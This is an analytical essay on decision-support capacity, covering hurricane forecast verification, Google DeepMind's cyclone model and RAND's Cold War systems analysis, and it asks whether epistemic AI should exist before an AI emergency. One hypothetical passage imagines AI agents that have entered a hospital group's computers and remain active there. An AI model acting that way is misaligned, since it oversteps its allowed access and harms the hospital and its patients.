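# Decision-support capacity built before a crisis and capacity improvised during one

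## Decision-support capacity and its parts

Decision-support capacity is whatever allows analysis to inform a decision: access to data, methods for analysing it, people who can use those methods, a record of how accurate their results have been, access to the decision-maker, and the legal authority to do the work and act on it. Weather services, public health agencies, central banks and defence ministries all have some of it. Much of the vocabulary comes from research on climate policy. The US National Research Council's *Informing Decisions in a Changing Climate* (2009) defined decision support as organised efforts to produce and spread information, and to help people use it, in order to improve decisions. Moss, Scarlett and colleagues (2014), in *Decision Support*, a chapter of the US National Climate Assessment, adopted that definition and listed trust between the producers and users of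 information as one result of good decision support. Political scientists use the related term "policy analytical capacity". Howlett (2007), in *Policy Analytical Capacity as a Source of Policy Failure*, argued that governments need a reasonably high level of it to avoid the most common kinds of policy failure.

Capacity depends partly on how much time is available. An agency may be able to produce good analysis in a year but none within days. How much of the capacity has to exist before a crisis, and how much can people build after it starts?

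### The six components

Data access means that analysts can get the observations they need, in time and in a form they can use. *How does policy modelling work in practice?* (Hadley, Rich and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 27 epidemic modellers, scientific advisers and officials from 13 countries about the use of models during COVID-19. Much of its advice depends on how a country organises its modelling, but it recommends strong data access to everyone.

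Methods and models, such as a storm-surge simulation or a well-made spreadsheet, turn the data into findings relevant to the decision.

Trained people run the method, notice when it goes wrong and explain what the result means. These people can be harder to find than the software. *Technology to advance infectious disease forecasting for outbreak management* (2019) describes federal, state and local public health agencies in the United States that struggle to recruit and keep scientists who can develop, interpret and communicate quantitative results.

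Modellers build a record of accuracy through verification, the routine comparison of past forecasts with what happened. Without that record, people outside the modelling team have little reason to believe even an accurate model. Hadley and colleagues list such checking among the things that earn modellers trust and legitimacy with governments.

The channel between analysts and decision makers carries results to the decision makers and questions back to the analysts. *How decision makers can use quantitative approaches to guide outbreak responses* (2019) suggests assigning at least one analyst to work with the key decision makers, learn what they need and explain the team's output to them. Such contact is often missing. *Using "outbreak science" to strengthen the use of models during epidemics* (Rivers, Chretien and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey of 39 influenza practitioners at three US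 public health organisations, in which about one in five communicated directly with modellers and 59% wanted more frequent contact.

Legal authority covers both the analysts' right to obtain and share data and someone's power to act on the results. Rivers and colleagues list data-sharing restrictions among the obstacles modellers faced in recent epidemics. On the power to act, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) advises that public warnings should carry the authority of government and that countries should write each body's role into their regulations.

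A hypothetical example shows how these parts depend on one another. A storm is 48 hours from a coastal city, and 40,000 people live in a low-lying district that takes 30 hours to clear. Evacuating the district costs $20 million and would prevent $200 million of harm if the sea floods it. On average, evacuating is cheaper when the probability of a flood is above 20/200, or 10%. The city's engineers run their surge model and estimate that probability at 15%.

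That seems to justify an evacuation order. But the city may have no record of the model's accuracy, because nobody has compared its probabilities with the floods that followed. If floods have come only a third as often as the model implied, the real chance is about 5% and the mayor should let people stay at home, but she has no way to find out. If she has the record but no tide-gauge data, the model starts from a guessed water level. Without the engineers, nobody on duty can run it. Without a channel for sending her the result, it goes unread until morning. And if state law reserves evacuation orders to the governor, whose office has never heard of the model, the mayor has a sound answer but no power to act on it. In each case the city has paid for five components and gets little from them.

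WMO draws a similar lesson about early warning systems, which it divides into forecasting, risk analysis, dissemination and emergency plans. It warns that failure in one "could lead to the failure of the whole system". "Could" is appropriate because the components can partly substitute for one another. A harbour master with forty years' experience can make up for a poor model, and a mayor may act on the word of an adviser she trusts without having seen any verification. Emergency plans lie outside decision support. If the city has no buses, a well-informed evacuation order will not move the people who have no cars.

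### Standing and improvised capacity

Standing capacity exists and is in use before the crisis begins, whereas improvised capacity is what people assemble once it has begun. Standing capacity must be in use because a model that no one has run for six years may need as much work as a new one. Rivers and colleagues wanted agencies to build and refine their epidemic models between major epidemics, using historical datasets and routine disease reports. They observed that governments had instead mobilised modellers reactively, for SARS, chikungunya and the 2009 influenza pandemic, and that few if any permanent investments followed, even where the models had been influential. Working relationships also need to be kept active between crises. *Coordinating the real‐time use of global influenza activity data* (2019) treats trust built during ordinary flu seasons as critical to the use of modelling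 in the next pandemic.

Standing and improvised capacity differ in degree, because an organisation can have one component ready and lack another. South Korea ranked ninth on a 2019 global index of pandemic preparedness, but the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed there reported no dedicated infectious-disease modelling teams when COVID-19 arrived. Research groups with some modelling experience worked separately and sent their reports to the government, where an influential infectious-disease specialist who was not a modeller interpreted them. The country therefore had a respected interpreter but had to improvise much of the modelling. Australia's modellers had a long-standing relationship with government. Before the pandemic they had also worked with social scientists on citizen juries about vaccine allocation, but behavioural and social scientists were largely absent from the modelling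 networks during the response. A national preparedness score does not show these differences, so it makes more sense to assess whether each component was ready, partly ready or absent.

### Lead time and warning time

Lead time is how long a component takes to build. Warning time is the time between recognising a crisis and having to make the decision. People can improvise a component only if its lead time is no longer than the warning time.

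In the invented city, the storm is 48 hours away and clearing the district takes 30 hours, so the warning time is 18 hours. The city can improvise a new flood map, because an engineer can redraw it in an afternoon. It cannot improvise access to the harbour authority's gauge data if lawyers need six weeks to agree terms, and it cannot improvise a record of accuracy.

Lead times add up when one component has to wait for another. Verification can start only once data, method and people are working together, and then it has to wait for events. Suppose the engineers have given a 10% chance of flooding for each of 20 storms. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that floods occur as often as it predicts, about two of those storms should have brought a flood. But if the storms are independent, the chance that none did is still 0.9^20, or about 12%. Twenty storms without a flood would therefore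 leave the mayor unsure whether the model's probabilities are too high, and more money would not make the next storms come sooner.

An emergency may shorten lead times that consist mostly of waiting for permission, but it can't shorten the years it takes to train a modeller. *Technology to advance infectious disease forecasting for outbreak management* describes the long, bureaucratic processes by which health agencies acquire and secure software. A minister can waive a procurement rule in a day but may not do so, which is presumably why Hadley and colleagues advise modellers outside government to make agreements with the government in advance.

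Warning time also varies, and standing data collection can lengthen it, because an agency that watches a hazard continuously tends to recognise trouble earlier. A long crisis contains many decisions, each with its own deadline, so capacity that arrives too late for the first lockdown may still be in time for the decision to lift it.

### Epistemic AI and AI emergencies

Epistemic AI means AI systems built to help people find out what is true, forecast, or reason about a decision. One example is a fact-checking agent that, given a claim circulating with a photograph, would collect evidence and run a reverse image search to find the picture's source. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) envisages agents doing this work at scale. Forecasting systems are another example. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, offers a rough boundary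 in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). It separates "understanding", such as forecasting, policy development and geopolitical strategy, from "building", such as coding, biological research and robotics. The same underlying model may serve both purposes, so the boundary depends more on how a system is used than on its technology.

Epistemic AI supplies methods and may take over some of the work of trained people, but it does not come with a record of accuracy, a place in the mayor's morning briefing or the legal right to see confidential data. Forethought acknowledges part of this by treating the spread of AI findings, and the right degree of trust in them, as separate work from making the systems more capable. It also notes that a longer record of right and wrong AI answers to important real-world questions would help people evaluate such systems.

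An AI emergency is a situation caused by AI systems in which serious harm is under way or near and decisions cannot wait for ordinary study. For example, a company might discover that AI agents it operates have entered a hospital group's computers and are still active there. Its staff would have to choose within hours between cutting the agents off, which might destroy the evidence of what they altered, and watching them a little longer. A slow loss of jobs to automation could also do great harm, but it is not an AI emergency because it leaves time for commissions and surveys.

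The claim to be tested is that epistemic AI should be built and in use before an AI emergency. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes a similar claim. It argues that while AI is advancing quickly, even a small speed-up could make a protective capability available before the dangerous one it is meant to counter, and that good AI assistants could prevent catastrophic decisions by helping people make sense of fast-moving events. The claim tested here holds only if something epistemic AI depends on takes longer to build than the emergency will allow, and if preparing it early is worthwhile. The claim fails if a competent team could set up everything it needed after the alarm was raised. It is also weaker if tools built now will be out of date when the emergency comes, and Forethought expects some current work to be obsolete soon.

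### How past crises mislead

The historical record is a biased sample for testing such a claim. Disasters lead to inquiries, memoirs and academic papers. A crisis that an agency foresees and prevents may leave nothing to investigate, so it gets only a line in an annual report or no record at all.

A hypothetical example shows how this can mislead a reader. Suppose 100 threats arise, 80 of them in places with no standing capacity, and a quarter of the threats become disasters in prepared and unprepared places alike. There will be 25 disasters, 20 of them in unprepared places. Someone who reads all 25 inquiries learns that 80% of disasters struck unprepared places and concludes that preparation matters a great deal, although in this example it made no difference. The reader also needed to know about the 75 threats that did not become disasters, 60 of which arose in unprepared places. Those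 missing cases include successes of standing capacity and occasions when people improvised well enough that no one asked how. The gap in the record could therefore bias the comparison in favor of either side.

Even a well-documented success in decision support can be hard to evaluate. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention forecast up to 1.4 million cases if nobody intervened further and communities did not change their behaviour. Rivers and colleagues think that forecasts of this kind probably hastened the international response. The epidemic ended with far fewer cases, but we cannot tell from the case count alone whether the forecast was too high or whether it helped to prevent the outcome it described.

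The usual remedy would be a comparison group, but few officials will agree to be in one. *Decision Support and Learning*, a chapter in the National Research Council's 2009 report, notes that it is hard in practice to withhold a policy that people believe is beneficial in order to create a control case. The chapter also describes strong practical incentives against documenting failure, whereas public inquiries document it. An agency's small failures may go as unrecorded as its successes, leaving large, public failures to dominate the literature.

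Selection also affects the studies that look most systematic. Hadley and colleagues left out countries whose governments made little or no use of modelling during COVID-19, and 15 of their 27 interviewees were modellers. This suits their purpose of describing how modelling and policy fitted together, and they say they did not try to explain why some countries fared better. But their interviews cannot show what a government loses by having no modellers. Moss and colleagues state that aided decisions are in many cases more successful than unaided ones, but the organisations that seek help may be the ones that would have decided well without it.

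Hazards that recur every year, such as storms and influenza, are easier to learn from. A forecaster who issues a forecast each time builds a record of hits, misses and false alarms, including the seasons when little went wrong.

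## How hurricane forecasters built measured skill between storms

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) in Miami forecasts tropical storms and hurricanes in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Its forecasting is unusually well measured. The NHC issued 347 forecasts for Atlantic storms in 2024 and 240 in 2025, and after each season its staff compared them with what the storms did. The data, models, specialists and advisory system were all in daily use before any of those storms formed, so hurricane forecasting is standing capacity.

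### The forecast cycle

A forecast cycle begins at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. Coordinated Universal Time and ends three hours later, when NHC publishes its forecast. Each forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its intensity (its highest sustained wind speed) at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report, 2025 Hurricane Season*).

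The forecaster first uses satellites, and aircraft for many storms that threaten land, to work out where the storm is and how strong it is. The aircraft data also go into the computer models. From 2021 to 2025, NHC's track forecasts were more accurate at every forecast range when US coastal watches or warnings were in force, and Cangialosi and colleagues believe the extra observations are the reason. Forecasters can also send the aircraft where data are most needed. In September 2025, Hurricane Humberto and the system that became Imelda were so close together that each might have altered the other's path, so a jet flew around both on the same flight. According to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, NHC had never used that tactic before.

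Forecasters then consult the guidance, their word for the output of computer models. Dynamical models solve the equations that govern the atmosphere, while statistical models rely on how past storms behaved. A consensus, the forecasters' name for an ensemble, combines several models into one forecast. Large dynamical models can finish too late for the three-hour deadline. The noon run of the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US weather model, finishes at about 4 p.m., an hour after the noon forecast has gone out. NHC therefore uses the 6 a.m. run, shifted so that its forecast for noon matches the storm's observed noon position.

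A hurricane specialist then decides how far to trust each model and writes the official forecast. Model forecasts can change widely from one run to the next, and officials planning an evacuation can't change their plans every six hours. NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, as Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at a Miami television station, explains in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

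The forecast goes out in an advisory, with any watches and warnings. NHC issues a watch about 48 hours before it expects a storm surge or tropical-storm-force winds to arrive, and a warning about 36 hours before. The advisory also includes a map of the "cone", which shows the probable path of the storm's centre. NHC draws the cone from circles sized to contain two-thirds of its forecast errors from the previous five years, so the public can see on the map how large those errors have tended to be. For 2026 the circle for 72 hours ahead in the Atlantic has a radius of 95 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 km), down from 100 the year before.

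State and local officials, not NHC, order evacuations, and they have to weigh the advisory against what they know about roads, shelters and residents. In the invented city of the previous section, whose low-lying district takes 30 hours to clear, a mayor who waits for the warning has only six hours to decide. She will also sometimes order an evacuation that proves unnecessary. During Hurricane Helene in 2024, the warnings for parts of the Florida Panhandle, Alabama and western Georgia overstated what happened there. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report, 2024 Hurricane Season*, regard some overwarning as an expected consequence of an uncertain forecast.

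### Measuring error and skill

After a storm, NHC's analysts review the data and settle on a "best track", their final estimate of the storm's position and strength. Track error is the distance between the forecast and best-track positions. Intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds, in knots. NHC scores the original forecast even if it issues a special advisory before the next regular one, so forecasters can't improve their record by correcting a mistake a few hours later.

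Error alone can mislead, because some storms are harder to forecast than others. NHC therefore compares its track forecasts with those of a simple baseline model, CLIPER5. The baseline uses the storm's current motion and the typical behaviour of past storms, and contains no information about the current state of the atmosphere. Skill is the percentage by which the forecast improves on it:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

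If the baseline misses by 200 nautical miles and the forecast by 80, the skill is 100 × (200 − 80) / 200, or 60%. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and a forecast worse than the baseline has negative skill. For 48-hour Atlantic forecasts in 2025, the baseline missed by 190.6 nautical miles on average and NHC by 53.4, for a skill of 72%.

The intensity forecasts of 2025 show why the baseline matters. At 48 hours they were off by 13.7 knots on average, 37% more than in the previous five years. But the storms were also harder to forecast, and the error of the intensity baseline was 40% larger than usual. NHC's skill therefore rose slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%.

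The baseline is only a rough guide to forecast difficulty. Between 1990 and 2009, its yearly error accounted for 67% of the variation in NHC's yearly track error for 24-hour forecasts, but only 23% for 120-hour forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues consider it suitable for a season or longer, but less useful for a single storm.

When NHC compares models, it uses only the forecast times for which every model has a result, so a model cannot score better by missing the difficult storms. NHC also checks its probability forecasts. In 2025, forecasters made 664 estimates of the chance that a patch of disturbed weather in the Atlantic would become a tropical cyclone. The estimates for the next 48 hours were generally well calibrated, although those between 70% and 90% were slightly too low.

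Outsiders can repeat much of this work because the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page provides the errors of individual Atlantic forecasts back to 1970. Extending that record every year takes staff and aircraft, so it is vulnerable to cuts at US weather agencies.

### Falling errors, and the 2024 and 2025 seasons

NHC's one- to three-day track errors in the Atlantic are up to 75% smaller than they were a few decades ago, and its four- and five-day errors there have fallen by 60–70% over the past 20 years. In the eastern Pacific, one- to three-day errors have fallen by 60–70% since 1990, but the five-year average has levelled off recently.

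Intensity forecasts have improved less. The hardest cases involve rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. NHC's forecasts for these episodes were on average 26 knots too low in 2010–14 and 16 knots too low in 2020–24.

Some of the progress came through the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program, run by NHC's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). A consensus method named after the program, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and tries to correct the model's usual biases, so it depends on an archive of each model's earlier errors. HCCA was the best of the main track consensus methods in the Atlantic in 2025, and over 2023–25 it was about as skilful as NHC's official forecasts. The program's contribution to the long-run fall in errors is harder to determine, because satellites and computers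 were improving too.

The US government sets NHC annual targets for its 48-hour Atlantic forecasts. The targets were the same in 2024 and 2025.

| Atlantic forecasts, 48 hours ahead | 2024 | 2025 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean track error (nautical miles) | 45.4 | 53.4 | 52 |
| Mean intensity error (knots) | 11.4 | 13.7 | 10 |
| Track skill | 77% | 72% | none |
| Rapid intensification episodes in the season | 34 | 23 | none |

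The 2024 track forecasts set accuracy records at every range from 12 to 120 hours. In 2025 NHC set no Atlantic records and narrowly missed its track target, although its track errors were below the five-year average at every range. In the eastern Pacific, it set records at ranges from 24 to 120 hours.

NHC missed the intensity target in both 2024 and 2025, and its analysts blame rapid intensification. There were 34 episodes in 2024, nearly twice the average of the preceding ten years. 2025 had fewer, but they made up about 10% of all forecasts. The forecasters underestimated how fast Milton and Rafael would strengthen in 2024, and they had large errors again in 2025 while Humberto was intensifying. They also overestimated how much Jerry would strengthen.

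NHC scores its forecasts of rapid intensification by dividing the number of correct forecasts by the number of times the event was forecast, occurred, or both. With six hits, three misses and three false alarms, the score is 6/12, or 0.5. By this measure, NHC's official forecasts for 2023–25 scored higher than the models available to it in real time.

### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa became a tropical storm on 21 October 2025 in weak steering winds, and the models disagreed widely about where it would go. Five days before landfall, when its winds were 40 knots, NHC forecast that it would be a 125-knot Category 4 hurricane over western Jamaica. The forecast issued four days before landfall put the storm within 11 nautical miles of its eventual position. Nearly three days before landfall, NHC forecast that Melissa would strike Jamaica at Category 5. It came ashore on 28 October with winds of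 160 knots, equal to the strongest Atlantic landfall on record.

Before Hurricane Melissa, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) had never explicitly forecast Category 5 for a storm still at Category 1. The forecasters credited part of their confidence to an AI model from Google DeepMind (Freedman, 2025, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*). In Reinhart's comparison, though, NHC's official intensity forecasts for Melissa had smaller errors than all the models up to 96 hours ahead.

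Preliminary counts are 45 deaths in Jamaica and 43 in Haiti, with $8.8 billion of damage in Jamaica. These figures can't measure the value of the forecasts, because nobody knows how many people would have died with one day less notice.

### What a better forecast is worth

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) puts the world's economic losses from tropical cyclones at $1.4 trillion over 50 years, or about $28 billion a year. Forecasts can prevent only part of these losses, because people with enough notice can leave, shutter windows and move their cars, but cannot move their houses.

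Better forecasts are worth money when they change someone's decision. In the invented city, an evacuation costs $20 million and prevents $200 million of harm if a flood comes, so it pays whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. If the surge model estimates a 15% chance of a flood for every approaching storm, the mayor evacuates each time, at $20 million a storm. A better model sorts the same storms into two equal groups, one with a 28% chance and the other with a 2% chance, and she evacuates only for the first. Evacuations then cost an average of $10 million a storm, and preventable flood harm adds $2 million (half of 2% of $200 million). The total is $12 million, so the better model saves $8 million a storm.

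Another model might sort the storms into groups with chances of 12% and 18%. This is also more informative than giving every storm a 15% chance, but both groups are above the mayor's 10% threshold for evacuating, so she still evacuates every time and saves nothing. Lead time matters too, because a more accurate 12-hour forecast reaches her too late to help with the evacuation, though it may help the rescue crews.

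### Google DeepMind's model enters the record

On 12 June 2025 Google DeepMind launched a public website for its experimental cyclone forecasts and announced a partnership with NHC (*How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI*, 2025). The model learned patterns from nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. It uses those patterns to project the current weather forward step by step, instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. In 2025 it produced 50 slightly different forecasts at a time, which helps forecasters judge how uncertain the outcome is. NHC scores the average of those forecasts.

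Before the season started, Google let forecasters run its DeepMind model on past storms. The results were good enough for NHC to consider the model in real time alongside its other models, according to Norcross's *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* (2026). NHC began using AI models in operations in late June, its operations chief Dan Brown says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). By the end of August, James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, had scored the forecasts for that month's Hurricane Erin. He found that DeepMind's model had the best track and intensity forecasts for the first three days, according to Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025).

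NHC published its own full-season comparison in March 2026. These are the mean Atlantic track errors for 2025, in nautical miles, from Cangialosi and colleagues. They exclude the season's first two storms because DeepMind's forecasts were not available for them.

| Hours ahead | 24 | 48 | 72 | 96 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPER5 baseline | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 377.2 | 428.8 |
| GFS | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
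| HCCA consensus | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| NHC official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

At 48 hours, DeepMind's skill was 78%, compared with 74% for the official forecast, but its lead had nearly disappeared at 96 hours and it was behind at 120. In the eastern Pacific, the model was strongest at long ranges, with a five-day error of 87.3 nautical miles compared with NHC's 111.9. Its intensity forecasts roughly matched NHC's at most ranges in the Atlantic but were worse at every range in the eastern Pacific.

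In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that over many storms the official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any single model. His colleagues' figures for 2025 track forecasts contradict his claim about skill at most ranges.

In 2026, NHC added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus methods. In Franklin's preliminary figures as of 6 September, covering the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's track errors were up to 30% lower than NHC's at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as NHC's, and HCCA's were the most accurate. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's forecasts had the lowest average error but were inconsistent, and Franklin judged that NHC had settled on the right track sooner.

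The Atlantic's first hurricane of 2026, Isaias, did not form until October. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* describes how NHC kept close to DeepMind's forecast from the first advisory. Conventional models at first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted one to the western Florida Panhandle, where Isaias came ashore near Destin at Category 2. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts Isaias as the year's only Atlantic hurricane, so most of the 2026 evidence on hurricanes must come from the Pacific.

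### Why adoption was so fast

New hurricane models usually take years to refine, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). NHC based a hurricane forecast on an AI model about 15 months after it first used such models operationally, probably because it already had a way to measure them. Forecasters could run a new model on past storms whose tracks they knew, score its live forecasts from the first week, and compare it with every other model on the same storms.

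During the 2025 season, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts ran another AI model alongside its physics-based model, which is among the best in the world. The AI model forecast tracks better than the physics-based one but showed essentially no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Without verification, the good track forecasts might have persuaded forecasters to trust its wind speed forecasts as well.

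Verification matters more for AI models because forecasters can't easily inspect how they reach their answers. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ that he does not know why DeepMind's model gets its forecasts right. A forecaster who doubts a physics-based model can look for the fault in its winds or moisture. The main reason to trust DeepMind's model is its record of accurate forecasts.

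NHC's verification system can't by itself explain why DeepMind's model proved itself so quickly, because NHC also had that system during all the years when new models took much longer. DeepMind's model must therefore have differed in other ways.

A large improvement in forecasting can show up in a single season, whereas a modest one may take several seasons to distinguish from luck. If two models are equally good, so that each has an even chance of doing better on any one storm, the chance that a particular one wins at least six storms out of ten is 38% (386/1,024), but the chance that it wins at least nine is about 1% (11/1,024). Chalumeau and Renard (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that DeepMind's model gave better probabilistic forecasts of storm location than the European Centre's set of physics-based forecasts for 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated. They also found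 weaknesses in its intensity forecasts and in how well the spread of its forecasts reflected the real uncertainty.

NHC's director, Michael Brennan, thinks another reason the model does better on intensity than earlier AI models is that NHC worked with Google to train it on NHC's best tracks. The earlier models had learned from data that were not specific to hurricanes. If he is right, the archive helped both to train the model and to test it. Brown adds that physics-based models produced the baseline on which the AI models trained.

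The model also produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's specialised chips, which makes it practical to replay many old storms before a season begins. Google's engineers worked closely with scientists at NHC and Colorado State University to develop it (Michigan Public, 2025), which helped too. NHC took little risk by admitting the model, since its forecasters already blended several models and could ignore a new one that did badly.

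These close relations could bias the evaluation, because some of the people who measured the model also helped to develop it. Cangialosi, Martinez, Hogsett and Franklin are co-authors of Google DeepMind's paper on it in *Nature*. The model was also trained on NHC's best tracks, and NHC then scored it against new best tracks made in the same way, which might make its errors look slightly smaller. The best track typically smooths out wobbles of five to ten miles, so this effect would hardly explain a lead of 15 nautical miles at three days. The public error data and the outside check by Chalumeau and Renard also make a large bias unlikely.

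So verification was probably one of several causes of the speed, and it helped mainly by showing forecasters how far they could rely on the model. The later repair of the European Centre's AI model shows that building the tool now accounts for little of the wait. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction for the model's intensity forecasts that Claude Fable 5, a large language model, designed and built in a few hours on instructions from one scientist. In tests on the 2025 storms, the correction cut the model's intensity error to about a third of its previous size, according to Lowry. It has not yet been shown to work on storms that occurred after it was built, and the developers have yet to extend it to the sets of multiple forecasts that professional forecasters prefer. But they could test it at once because NHC and other agencies had spent decades recording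 where storms went and how strong they became, and no comparable archive exists for AI emergencies.

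## What Cold War systems analysis prepared, and what it did in a crisis

American military planners in the 1950s had to choose bombers, bases and missiles years before anyone might use them, with no past nuclear exchanges to learn from. Some turned to systems analysis, which compares whole military programmes by what each would cost and achieve. It grew out of the operational research of the Second World War, and one of its pioneers was RAND, a research organisation in California that worked largely for the US Air Force.

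### How the method works

Alain Enthoven, an economist who left RAND for the Pentagon in 1960, explained systems analysis in an interview during the last weeks of the Johnson administration (LBJ Presidential Library, *Oral History Transcript*, 1968). The analyst first states the objective in measurable terms, then lists all the ways to reach it and estimates what each would cost and achieve. The best option is the one that achieves the most for a fixed budget, or that reaches a fixed objective at the lowest cost.

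When programmes are compared on cost and effectiveness, it matters that one of the two is fixed. Suppose one programme would protect 60 bombers from attack for $4 billion and another would protect 90 for $9 billion. The first protects more bombers per dollar, but it is inadequate for a country that needs 80 to survive.

The word "systems" refers to the breadth of the comparison. An analyst who wants to know how many B-52 bombers to buy also looks at their airfields, pilots, supplies and warning radar, and at the other nuclear forces that might do the same job.

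Many of the inputs to a systems analysis are guesses. Enthoven's staff often ran a calculation three times, with the lowest plausible value of an uncertain quantity, the highest, and the one they thought most probable. If all three gave the same answer, nobody needed to argue about that quantity. If they didn't, the decision maker had to judge which value was right, or hedge against being wrong. *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968), a textbook based on RAND's courses for officers and officials, has a chapter on uncertainty with further remedies, such as delaying the decision or gathering more information. Another remedy is *a fortiori* analysis, in which the analyst settles doubtful points in favour of the option that seems likely to lose, so that the conclusion is safer if that option still loses.

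### RAND's study of bomber bases

In the summer of 1951 the Air Staff at Air Force headquarters asked RAND how well the American bomber force could fight if it came under atomic attack. The RAND team finished the study in 1953 and briefed it widely within the Air Force. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) documents it in full.

Most of the force were B-47s, medium jet bombers that could attack targets up to 1,750 nautical miles away without refuelling. The Soviet industrial heartland was 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from the bases in the United States. The team started from a plan under which about 1,600 B-47s, some of them reconnaissance versions, would be based mainly in the United States in peacetime. When war began, nearly all those ready for combat would move to about 70 bases overseas, which were closer to their targets but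 also close to Soviet bombers.

The team compared four kinds of base system for 1956–61.

| Where the bombers operate from in wartime | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Overseas bases near the Soviet Union | Short flights, but too little warning to get the bombers away before an attack |
| Overseas bases further back | Still more vulnerable than any system with its operating bases in the United States |
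| US bases, with refuelling in the air | Less vulnerable, but so expensive that the country could afford far less striking power |
| US bases, with refuelling on the ground overseas | The greatest destructive potential and the most flexibility; the preferred system |

The cost of refuelling B-47s from tanker aircraft rose with distance, from three times the cost of flying them unrefuelled when the target was 3,600 nautical miles away to five times at 4,200 and ten times at 5,200. Adding an overseas refuelling base raised the three-year cost of a B-47 wing by only about 15%. The team estimated that a summer campaign to destroy 80% of a set of Soviet industrial targets would cost 3.2 times as much with air refuelling as with ground refuelling. Refuelling bases were also less exposed than operating bases, because the bombers would spend only a small fraction of their time there.

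Bombers at home were also vulnerable. If 120 Soviet bombs fell on US bases in one surprise strike, 75–85% of the medium bombers could be lost, leaving 240 to 400 of a force of 1,600. With adequate warning, the loss would be below 20%, leaving more than 1,280. Many of the bases were too near the edge of the planned radar network to get that warning.

Some of the remedies were cheap. Wohlstetter and colleagues wanted radar reports of unidentified aircraft to trigger an evacuation automatically. The threshold would be low enough to send the bombers away two or three times a year, which would also have given the crews practice. They asked for extra taxiways, and for skeleton crews at the bases with the poorest warning.

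The team admitted that it had no reliable knowledge of what the Soviet Union would be able to do in 1956, so it varied the number of bombs aimed at each base and the chance that they would arrive. Evacuation performed well across these variations. Spreading the bombers over many small bases did not, because its value depended too heavily on how many bombs the enemy used. The team also considered how the enemy might adapt. If bombers flew the shortest routes from the United States, Soviet commanders could mass their fighters in the north, whereas refuelling bases all around the Soviet Union would force them to spread the fighters out.

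The cost comparison was somewhat like an *a fortiori* test, because two of its assumptions favoured air refuelling, which still did much worse. It left out the bombers that might be lost while refuelling several times in the air, and it let the air-refuelled force save money by holding some bombers back from each strike.

The study's effect is harder to judge. By 1954 the Air Force's plans already had many elements of the preferred system and were moving closer to it, partly because the Soviet stockpile was growing. RAND's briefings may have helped, but the Air Force might have made the same changes without them.

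The advice also went out of date quickly, and the team had to start again on the same problem almost as soon as it had solved it. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be useless against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with essentially no warning and which the Soviet Union might have by the end of the decade.

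### From RAND to McNamara's Pentagon

By 1959 Enthoven was frustrated at RAND. He thought he and his colleagues were doing good studies of important problems, but that the studies were ending up in the files. RAND had methods and trained people, but its channel to decision-makers was weak.

The Pentagon had its own analysts in the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which the first Secretary of Defense set up in 1948 to advise both his office and the heads of the armed services. According to *Analytical Support for the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, a history by the Institute for Defense Analyses, the group had about 50 professionals, half of them military. It produced 15 reports by 1955, had trouble recruiting civilians under civil service rules, and fell seriously behind with its work.

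Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961 and appointed Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics department, as his comptroller. Hitch brought in Enthoven to lead the systems analysis work. The work began in the comptroller's office and moved to a separate office in 1965, with Enthoven as an assistant secretary.

Hitch and Enthoven started with the budget, which had listed spending by type, such as personnel, procurement and research. They added a second breakdown by military mission, such as strategic retaliation or tactical air power, so that the Secretary could see all the spending on each mission. They also kept a forward plan that projected the consequences of decisions already made, as a baseline for judging new proposals. Together these became known as the planning-programming-budgeting system.

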